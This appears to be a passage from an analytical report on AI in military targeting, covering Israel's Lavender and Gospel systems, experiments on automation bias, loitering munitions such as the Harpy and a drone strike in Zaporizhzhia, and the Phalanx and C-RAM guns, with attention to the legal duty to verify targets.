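The sample also measured "affiliation with Hamas", according to +972, and Hamas ran a government as well as an armed wing. A clerk or a policeman could therefore count as a correct result without being a lawful target. If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

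### What the army says

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer account on the IDF's website (IDF 2024, last updated 19 October 2026) says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst independently examines the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The account also says that neither a Gospel suggestion nor a person's presence in Lavender can be the sole basis for an attack, and that staff assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike, never by category.

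Most of this describes rules, and the officers say that practice departed from those rules with the army's approval. But the IDF also contradicts the officers' account of the early weeks, saying that in practice an analyst always identifies the target and that the reports are completely false.

The evidence favours the officers' claim that Lavender makes predictions. In a 2023 lecture, footage of which +972 obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system, which he didn't name, that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. According to an extract on the technology site Slashdot, the Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender itself uses a percentage score to predict whether a Palestinian belongs to a militant group. The army also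 seems to accept part of the criticism about scale. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. In November 2023 the army's spokesperson promoted Gospel as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace".

The evidence on human review is more mixed. The same Post extract describes a rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. Two people familiar with the matter said the army cut the requirement to one at the start of the war. This supports the claim that standards fell, but it is hard to reconcile with a check that consisted only of listening for a man's voice. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the investigation.

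Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation and call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. That may be right, but it is compatible with very short reviews. Commanders who accept a 10 per cent error rate may also decide that a long review is a waste of time, which is how the officers explain the 20 seconds. Records of how long reviewers spent and how many targets they refused could settle the matter, but they are not public.

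### Applying the five questions

Gospel is a target nomination system because it identifies particular buildings as candidate targets. The IDF says the software only directs an analyst's research, which resembles decision support, but the research is meant to establish whether the building is a target, and the army itself has spoken of producing targets with Gospel. The classification holds whichever account of the human review is correct, because nomination already assumes that people will approve or refuse the candidates.

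Lavender is harder to classify. If an analyst who is already investigating a man uses it to look up what several sources have recorded about him, Lavender is decision support, as the IDF says. The same code becomes target nomination when the army sets a threshold and sends every name above it to the people who approve strikes.

The accounts also differ over who determines each target. The IDF says the analyst does. The officers say people chose only a class of targets, men who scored above a certain number, and the software determined who belonged to it.

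The two sides agree that people must still act after the software produces a name. Neither system can fire anything. Somebody approves the name, somebody estimates the civilian deaths, and an aircrew flies to the house and drops a bomb. B. said that a marked man "immediately became a target" once he was at home, but he was describing an automatic alert, after which the air force still had to attack. Neither system is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition or the Geneva text.

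The limits people approved beforehand were the score threshold, the requirement that the target be male and the permitted number of civilian deaths. If the officers are right, these limits largely determined which targets were attacked, a decision that is supposed to be made when a person approves each target. The limits resemble the engagement envelope of an autonomous weapon, although people nominally approved every target.

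By the IDF's account, the reviewers had the time and information to refuse a target, but by the officers' account they had neither. In the officers' version, the lack of information was worse than the lack of time, because even a reviewer with an hour to spare could not have told from a man's voice that he had been wrongly flagged.

### Is a 20-second approval an approval?

Some critics conclude that Lavender was in effect an autonomous weapon. An article in The Conversation argues that Lavender and Where's Daddy? together automated finding, fixing, tracking and targeting, and that autonomous warfare therefore already exists.

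The best argument for this view is that human approval may not affect which men die. If a reviewer approves every man on the list and refuses every woman, a simple voice classifier could do the job with the same result. The officers said they treated the output "as if it were a human decision". If selecting a target means determining which particular person forces will attack, the software selected these men. A practical argument is that if a brief human check is enough to keep a system outside the rules on autonomous weapons, a government can avoid those rules by adding an approval step.

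In an Opinio Juris essay on decision support, Anna Nadibaidze makes a more cautious version of the argument. She writes that having a human involved does not guarantee judgement suited to the context, and that Gospel and Lavender appear to have been used in practice to validate targets, even if the army intended them as databases. If so, the software was doing the checking that people should have done on its output. Nadibaidze also quotes the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who worries that people will themselves become "killer robots" by deciding too mechanically.

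The reply is that people made the decisions that caused the harm. The officers said the army chose to target junior militants, bomb them at home, accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each and stop checking individual names. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the carnage in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. Lawyers can hold the people who made them responsible, but describing the software as the killer makes that harder.

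The killings also depended on human approval, because without reviewers Lavender would have kept adding names to its list but nobody on it would have been killed. The army also apparently still investigated senior commanders individually, so calling Lavender an autonomous weapon would make the same software's category depend on the rank of the man it had flagged.

If the testimony is accurate, the critics are right that software selected the men the army attacked, but wrong that it also engaged them, because people applied the force. This distinction makes no difference to a man the software wrongly flagged, but it matters for deciding what to regulate. Even strict rules on weapons that fire by themselves would not have covered Lavender, but a rule on what people must know before they approve a target would have covered it.

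### The duty to verify

The law of war already contains a rule of that kind. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the objectives are military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. The IDF also lists feasible precautions among its obligations.

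"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the article sets no minimum time for a review. A few seconds may be enough to review a tank that is firing at one's own troops. But membership of an armed group isn't visible, so a reviewer can establish it only from evidence that somebody has to read, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants.

Defenders of the Lavender procedure can argue that the sample was a form of verification, because staff measured how often the software was right and judged the rate acceptable. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument has some weight, since human analysts also make mistakes and nobody has published their error rate for comparison. But Article 57 concerns the objectives of a particular attack, and the sample only estimated the accuracy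 of the list as a whole. Knowing that 90 percent of the names are right doesn't show which ones are wrong, and the army could have looked for those by reading the files.

The main legal difficulty is whether it was feasible to read the files. One officer told +972 that in war there is no time to investigate every target. But time was short largely because the army chose to expand the list from a few dozen senior commanders to tens of thousands of people. If attacking more people could make it infeasible to verify targets, the duty to verify them would be weakest in the largest bombing campaigns, where civilians need it most.

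Dorsey and Bo examine the reported Israeli practice in light of these duties. They challenge the assumption that recommendation software merely augments human decisions, and they identify cognitive bias, system error and speed as pressures that can distort oversight and accountability. The officers describe all three: reviewers came to trust a system that was usually right, the system linked phones to the wrong people, and the demand for targets left no time to discover this. The pressures also compound one another, since a hurried reviewer who trusts the software is unlikely to notice a mistaken phone record. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

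The error rate also affects proportionality. A commander who weighs 15 civilian deaths against the death of one militant is assuming that the target is a militant. If there is a one-in-ten chance that he isn't, the expected military advantage is smaller, and the strike may kill a sixteenth civilian.

The IDF's rules require an independent examination of every target, and the IDF says that analysts carry one out. It does not defend the procedure that the officers describe, so the IDF and its critics disagree mainly about what happened and less about what the law requires.

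### Experiments on automation bias

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a military setting with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

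Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

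People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and somewhat more often when the researchers had described the adviser as well tested.

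This is useful evidence about reliance but weaker evidence about bias, because the main measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The researchers also did not assign people their knowledge of AI, which may correlate with other traits that affect how people respond to advice.

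A newer study suggests that military personnel perform this task differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | General public | West Point cadets |
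|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice from an AI or a human | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the AI-advised rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated probability of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the AI-advised rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

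The two figures for following wrong advice differ because the lower one also counts rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The estimated probability is therefore more informative, and by that measure cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians.

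Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and experience with AI may reduce automation bias, but say they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft from the start. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians had taken part in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and the 3.9 per cent figure represents only 20 mistakes.

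The paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice is doubtful. The researchers say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 AI-advised rounds in total. The paper analyses 1,592, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, where keeping the first answer doesn't show aversion to the AI's advice.

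The larger problem is that these results may not apply to a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see that the advice was wrong by comparing the aircraft with a guide. They left out the harder rounds, in which an identifying feature was completely hidden. The task of the reviewer B. describes was much more like the harder rounds, because a man's voice contains no evidence of whether he belongs to Hamas. The experiment also did not test what happens after people spend weeks reviewing a system that is usually right. An earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

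Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from obedience. If an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault, and the staff may have no bias at all. The officers who spoke to +972 describe something close to this. B. knew that the software was wrong about one time in ten, but he approved its targets because the army had told him he only needed to check that the target was a man. Training him to be more sceptical would have achieved little while that instruction stood.

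## Drones that choose a target after launch

A loitering munition carries its own warhead, so software that picks out a target can also steer the weapon into it. Lavender could put a man's name on a list, but an aircrew still had to bomb his house. Some drones sold as autonomous don't choose their own targets. In Just Security, Noah Tan warns that defence firms describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. "Autonomous" can mean that a drone navigates without a radio link, that it pursues a target an operator has marked, or that it searches an area for anything matching a target profile.

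### Navigation, pursuit and search

Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot and from satellite navigation. To get round this, engineers can load the drone with pictures of the terrain, which its software compares with the view from an onboard camera to work out the route to a destination people have chosen. Outlook India (2026) notes that a drone that navigates this way may still need an operator to select and approve the target, so resistance to jamming doesn't make it an autonomous weapon.

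Pursuit begins after an operator has marked an object. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that automate much of the task of stopping an attack drone. The operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the software then guides the interceptor to that aircraft. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly argues that when a crew fires a radar-homing missile at a radar it has already identified, the seeker makes the shot more accurate but does not choose between targets.

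When a drone searches for its own target, people supply only a description of the target and an area to search. The software compares whatever it detects there with the description, and the drone attacks without further human approval if the match is close enough.

| Function | What people determine | What the software determines | If the expected target has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The destination | The route | The weapon hits the chosen place anyway |
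| Pursuit | The particular object | The path to it | The weapon has nothing to attack |
| Search | A kind of object and an area | Which object to attack, if any | The weapon may attack another match |

In this classification, to "select" means to determine which vehicle the weapon destroys. Only search clearly leaves this to the software, because nobody could have pointed to the object before the weapon found it. People still write the target description and draw the search area, so one could argue that they select too. Sari partly agrees, arguing that selection is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon.

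A single drone can combine several functions. Tan describes the quadcopters that Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, and their software could identify and rank targets, but operators selected the final targets on their screens. The ranking was therefore target nomination, and anything the software did after the operator chose a target was pursuit.

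### Harpy

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries to destroy air-defence radars, could already search for targets in the early 1990s. Sari explains how it works, drawing on the manufacturer's description. The crew programs a patrol area before launch. The drone flies there, circles and listens for radar signals, comparing each with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. When a signal matches, the drone dives on the transmitter, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Nobody confirms the target, and the crew can launch the drone without knowing where any radar is.

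A drone can choose a target after launch without modern AI. A radar signal has measurable properties, such as its frequency, that ordinary software can compare with a list. The Harpy already chose its targets this way, and choosing a target after launch is what matters for classification. A camera image of a lorry is much harder to match, which is why machine learning has widened the range of targets a weapon can search for.

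Tan says the Harpy was "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The "arguably" seems unnecessary, since the drone selects and engages a radar with no operator after launch. The hostile radars in its area are a class of targets rather than a specific group, since the crew may not know of any of them.

Other weapons that home on radar signals may or may not count as autonomous. Sari cites a Brookings commentary that contrasts the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours, with the American HARM missile, which people direct and which has only a short flight to find its target. Sari adds that a homing missile becomes more like the Harpy in its autonomy if a crew widens its settings to let it attack any target of a given class within a search area.

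### One airframe, two classifications

The Harpy is built to search for targets, but newer munitions can have that ability without using it. According to Just Security, one operator can supervise a team of Anduril's Altius drones linked by the firm's Lattice software. The drones are operator-supervised autonomous weapons if they attack unless the operator stops them, but semi-autonomous if they wait for approval of each attack, as Anduril's chief executive has described.

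A crew in a hurry can't skip the approval step if a software setting prevents the drone from attacking without a command. If only the crew's written orders require the command, a commander can remove that requirement by issuing new ones. Tan attributes the restriction on the Altius to both its design and its operating procedure but doesn't explain how much each contributes.

In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, made by the American firm AeroVironment, an operator flew the munition for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when its guidance system could stay on the selected target even if the radio link failed. If the operator gave up control earlier, the munition would follow the target on its own for longer, but the operator would still have chosen it. The Switchblade would become an autonomous weapon if a setting allowed its software to look for a target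 that nobody had marked, or to switch to another target when it lost the first.

The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli firm Rafael, is a guided munition with automatic target recognition. In standard use, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular one to each weapon. Sari cites a 2019 report in which Rafael said that the customer's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether a weapon that can't find its assigned target may attack something else. Rafael also said that it might add automatic selection of a second target in an upgrade. With that upgrade, identical weapons could belong in different categories if one air force let them select a second target and another didn't.

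### Kargu-2 in Libya

The main difficulty with the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, is that modes and procedures are hard to reconstruct after an attack. Libyan government forces reportedly used it against retreating rival troops in March 2020. A United Nations panel of experts, quoted by Sari, described it in a March 2021 report as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. According to Just Security, the munition reportedly found and attacked supply convoys and retreating troops with no data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous.

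The panel's wording does not establish whether the drone chose its own targets. A munition without a data link may be searching for targets or pursuing a convoy that an operator marked before the link failed. The word "find" suggests a search, but the phrase describes a capability, and a munition that can search can also fly with a person choosing its targets. Classifying the attacks requires knowing which mode the crews used and whether anyone had marked the vehicles or soldiers beforehand.

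STM disputes the claim that the weapon was fully autonomous. According to Tan, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes in full. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is useful evidence of how it intends customers to use the drone. It doesn't establish what the crews in Libya did.

Sari is also sceptical, but he applies a stricter test than the usual definitions do. He argues that even if the panel's account is correct, it doesn't show that the drone developed and formally validated its own targets. The Harpy doesn't do that either, and it is still an autonomous weapon. The public evidence is too limited to confirm or rule out an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2, so it is best treated as a possible case.

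### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A strike in Ukraine six years later is better documented, though the evidence is still incomplete. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in August, relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

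The examiners inferred this from several findings. The drones they recovered in the city, a mass-produced fixed-wing model called the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, reports that officials and an air-defence crew on duty that day said the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. If so, nobody was flying the drone or approving its target by radio during the attack. Pilots in this war also fly drones through fibre-optic cables, which need no antenna, so the examiners would have to rule out a cable as well.

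A missing antenna does not prove that software chose the target. Even according to the same account, a drone could follow a preprogrammed route with methods that aircraft autopilots have used for decades. Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars, inside the wreckage. The account's case is that a drone following a preprogrammed route would not need one. But the minicomputer also held pictures of the terrain, which let the drone follow visual landmarks, and matching pictures takes computing power too. The minicomputer would therefore make sense in a drone that only navigated.

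The strongest evidence is the module's code, which Ukrainian officials said was unencrypted and showed which types of target the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they are right, the drone could do more than navigate, and it had no radio link through which a person could have made the final choice.

Reporters have seen much less than the examiners. They saw the debris of two unexploded drones and photographed the module inside each. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, notes that the article it summarizes does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed Jetson Orins, which identifies the hardware but not the software. The account of the code comes from officials of a country at war with Russia, and Outlook India notes that the assessment does not rest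 on public confirmation from Russia.

The drone hit the wall on its way to the station, so its software may not have chosen a target yet. If the tanks never came into its camera's view, the three people died because of a navigation failure in a weapon that would have selected its target moments later.

The model of drone also doesn't show whether software or a pilot chose the target. Antena 3 reports that Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas in May, a few months after it started testing self-targeting on another fixed-wing drone, the V2U. Tan writes that the V2U can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. But Ukrainian air-defence experts said some of the V2U tests covered only the "last mile", in which software takes over after a pilot has selected the target.

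Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, makes her assessment conditional on the findings being correct. Her claim is limited to civilians, and an earlier report describes deaths among soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Ukraine has since tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that those drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had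 killed no civilians.

Even if the examiners are right, people could disagree about whether the operators or the software selected the target in Zaporizhzhia. The operators had chosen one petrol station in a known place. If the station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, much as a homing missile adjusts its point of impact, but if the target was a tank at the station, the software selected it. A defender of the attack could add that people had determined a "specific group of targets", namely the tanks at one station. Governments later agreed on that phrase in Geneva.

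That defence would be persuasive if the operators had studied pictures of the station, marked the tanks and confined the software to them, but much weaker if they had entered only a location and let the software attack any suitable object there. The reported code includes a list of target types, which fits the second version better. On the present evidence, the drone was probably an autonomous weapon, though it had very few targets to choose from. The headline's phrase "guided entirely by AI" is misleading if it suggests that people made no targeting decision, because they chose the station.

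### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

If a weapon searches for its own target, whoever has the legal duty to verify that target has only a description to check at launch. The ICRC suggests, as Sari reads it, that the operator must nevertheless complete the verification before launching. Sari argues that this can't be done. He divides the duty into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target and its circumstances.
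2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the law permits an attack on it.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the first three tasks concerned.

Sari's argument depends mainly on the last task. The treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people and objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. He finds the same reading in military manuals and court judgments. For example, the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. If software identifies the particular object only after launch, it has to do some of the verification.

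How much the software has to do depends on the weapon. With the Harpy, people complete the legal task beforehand by deciding that hostile air-defence radars may be attacked. The software then gathers signals, checks how well they match and confirms the particular radar. Sari considers this a modest share of the work, because the signal it matches is what puts the object in that category. He contrasts it with an imagined mission in which a weapon like the SPICE-250 searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery. Its software would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it would have to track the chosen vehicle until impact.

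Sari argues that people also can't finish assessing proportionality at launch. The proportionality rule prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison requires knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. A Harpy's crew may not know whether the radar the drone finds will be in a field or beside a block of flats, and the radar's signal doesn't contain that information.

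The argument is most open to challenge on feasibility. Sari himself stresses that the law requires only what is feasible, and operators can do nothing more once a drone without an antenna has taken off, so one could argue that their duty ends at launch, whatever the software does next. But they chose a drone they could not contact. If they could have used one with a radio link, or restricted the search to a smaller area, those precautions were feasible before launch. Counting these earlier choices seems the better reading, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by removing the antenna.

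The timing of verification matters less in the petrol station case than it would with a Harpy, because a petrol station doesn't move. Russian planners could have done most of the verification before launch by finding out where the station's tanks were and whether it supplied military vehicles. No public evidence shows that the station was a military objective. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

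If the station was not a lawful target, people either got the third task wrong or skipped it. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Recognising its propane tanks, however accurately, is no evidence of such a contribution, because a tank at an army depot can look just like one on a forecourt. This is an extreme form of the problem Sari identifies with learned visual features. The Harpy's match, by contrast, at least indicates that the radar belongs to a hostile air-defence system.

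Sari's argument applies more strongly to the people at the station. Planners could estimate how many customers would be there at a given hour, but not who would be there when the drone arrived. A pilot watching the camera feed might have seen people and turned the drone away. Kramer reports that some experts want AI in weapons for a related reason. They argue that a weapon that can make decisions before it strikes is safer than a shell that can't. That could be true of software trained to recognise civilians and break off an attack, but software trained only to find propane tanks would treat a crowded forecourt the same as an empty one.

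## Phalanx and C-RAM: firing within limits set in advance

Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships against missiles at close range, can choose and attack a target without anyone approving the shot, much like a drone that searches for its own targets. The main difference is that the crew expects Phalanx to fire only at things coming towards the ship. The US military has also used the gun on land since 2005, as part of C-RAM, a system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. In published accounts from Iraq, a person had to approve each shot by the land version, so the same gun can belong in different categories.

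### How the gun finds and hits a target

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own radars and computer. According to FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a technical description from the Federation of American Scientists, it can complete an engagement without help from the ship's other systems:

1. A search radar detects an object.
2. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat.
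3. A second radar tracks the object and aims the gun.
4. The gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 4,500 in later models.
5. The system tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target and corrects its aim.
6. The computer assesses whether the rounds have destroyed the target and stops the gun.

The second step replaces a person's judgement. FAS gives no thresholds for it, but describes the automatic targets as "incoming" anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level" aircraft, which implies a test of heading and speed. Radar can measure both almost immediately but can't measure intent, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could pass the same test.

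According to the blog Naval Gazing, Phalanx usually detects a target at about 6,000 yards, opens fire at about 2,000, and takes about three seconds to react to a new target. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, would cover 6,000 yards in about 18 seconds and the last 2,000 in about six. A sailor could stop the gun in that time but could hardly investigate the target. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 20 seconds at the higher rate of fire.

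### Automatic fire and fire on approval

Against missiles and fast aircraft, the gun carries out every step from detection to assessment automatically, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Operators can override it but don't have to approve its actions. In this mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, and its defensive use is exempt from senior review.

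The current model, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera for slower targets and those on the water. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes this as a "man-in-the-loop system" for use against small boats, helicopters, small aircraft and surface mines. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, says operators can track and identify such targets on a screen before engaging them. If an operator selects each target, the gun is a semi-autonomous weapon. A ship could therefore use the same gun in both categories within an hour, letting it fire automatically at a missile and having an operator select a speedboat as a target.

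The 2021 fact file adds drones to the list of Block 1B targets but no longer mentions a man in the loop. It therefore leaves open whether a person must approve a shot at a drone.

Crews can also prevent the gun from firing. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark had Phalanx in "standby mode" during an attack by an Iraqi aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Two missiles hit the ship and 37 sailors died. A year later, the commander of another US warship in the region told the Los Angeles Times (*Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*) that he had been about a minute from firing a longer-range missile at an approaching missile, with Phalanx set to fire automatically if the threat came close. He would decide whether to fire the longer-range missile himself, but he had authorised Phalanx in advance to fire at anything that got past it.

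On some later installations, the ship's command system can control the gun's mode and stored rules of engagement. On those ships, an inspector would have to examine both the command system and the gun to establish what Phalanx may do on its own.

### C-RAM and the order to fire

C-RAM stands for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. US forces introduced it in Iraq after an urgent request from commanders there in June 2004. According to a 2006 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, radars and other sensors detect a round in flight, computers predict where it will land, and loudspeakers warn people to take cover. At the time, seven bases had these functions but only one had the gun.

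Most of C-RAM is therefore decision support, and the question of autonomous fire applies only to its gun. The system also calculates where a round came from, so that the base commander can choose a "lethal or non-lethal response". If staff treat that launch point as a possible target, the calculation serves as target nomination.

In Iraq, crews fired the C-RAM gun only on an officer's order. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010) reports that operators had between three and 30 seconds to react to an attack. Soldiers in an operations centre processed the radar track and checked whether it matched the known characteristics of a rocket or mortar round. If it did and the airspace was clear, an officer called the battle captain gave the command to fire, and the crew fired the gun remotely.

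Other military reporters describe similar checks. Alperin (2009), in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, writes that staff had to confirm any incoming mortar round before the gun would fire. Twist (2010), in *Counter-attack System Brings Soldiers, Sailors Together*, quotes a sergeant at another base who described himself as the person who "acknowledges the incoming attack". Brabenec (2009), in *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, reports that the sailors operating the gun were the last people to check that the target wasn't a coalition aircraft.

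Under this procedure the land gun was semi-autonomous, because a person ordered fire at a particular incoming round. The accounts are good evidence of how the Army wanted crews to work in 2009 and 2010. They don't show whether the gun could also fire automatically, or whether crews ever let it do so.

Firing on land requires approval, even though the warning can be even shorter than at sea, because helicopters and transport aircraft constantly use the sky above a base and people live around it. The test office wrote that C-RAM units should be able to intercept rounds "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide". The ammunition also differs, probably for the same reason. At sea the gun fires solid metal penetrators, while the land version fires self-destructing rounds, according to Military Periscope, so that fewer misses come down intact.

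ARI, a US policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal engagements. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven seconds. Part of its evidence comes from laboratory research on drivers, so the figures may not apply exactly to gun crews. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include Phalanx in automatic mode.

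The time a reviewer needs depends on what there is to check. Checking a name on Lavender's list meant reading files, which nobody could do in 20 seconds. A battle captain mainly has to know whether any aircraft is near a rocket's path, and can keep track of that before the rocket is launched. At the short end of Hiatt's range, the captain approves a shot based almost entirely on work already done.

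### The parts of an engagement envelope

The table divides the limits on a defensive gun into eight parts. Published accounts identify the person responsible for some parts but not others, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

| Part | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Land gun in Iraq, 2009–10 | Who probably settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Anti-ship missiles and fast, low aircraft | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds | Engineers, through the software's criteria |
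| Trajectory | Towards the ship | Into a defined threat zone | Engineers, with a check by the operations centre on land |
| Sector | The directions the mount can cover | The parts of the sky where a shot is safe | Commanders and planners |
| Range | Opens fire at about 2,000 yards | Rounds within the gun's reach | Engineers |
| Duration | For as long as the mode stays on | One engagement for each command | The ship's captain; the battle captain |
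| Operating mode | Automatic | Fire on command | The ship's captain; the unit's commanders |
| Airspace coordination | The crew must know where friendly aircraft are | The battle captain checks before each shot | Commanders and operators |
| Ability to hold fire | Manual override, with seconds to use it | The gun waits unless somebody orders it to fire | Operators |

Most of the moral and legal justification for automatic fire comes from what the target is and where it is heading. An incoming rocket has nobody aboard, and its flight shows that an attack is under way. Sari objects to drones that search for targets because people can't finish verifying the target before launching them, but this objection is much weaker when the target is a rocket already in flight. Proportionality is also simpler, since the main danger to bystanders comes from debris, stray rounds and any aircraft nearby.

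Airspace coordination protects people the gun might hit by mistake, and it matters most when the gun is permitted to fire on aircraft. A fast, low aircraft may be attacking the ship, or it may be a friendly one off course, and speed and heading alone aren't enough to tell which. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them.

The sector, range and duration limits can't make a shot at the wrong object lawful, but they reduce how often such shots can happen and how far the damage reaches. The operating mode and the ability to hold fire determine who could have prevented a mistake, and therefore who should be held responsible for it.

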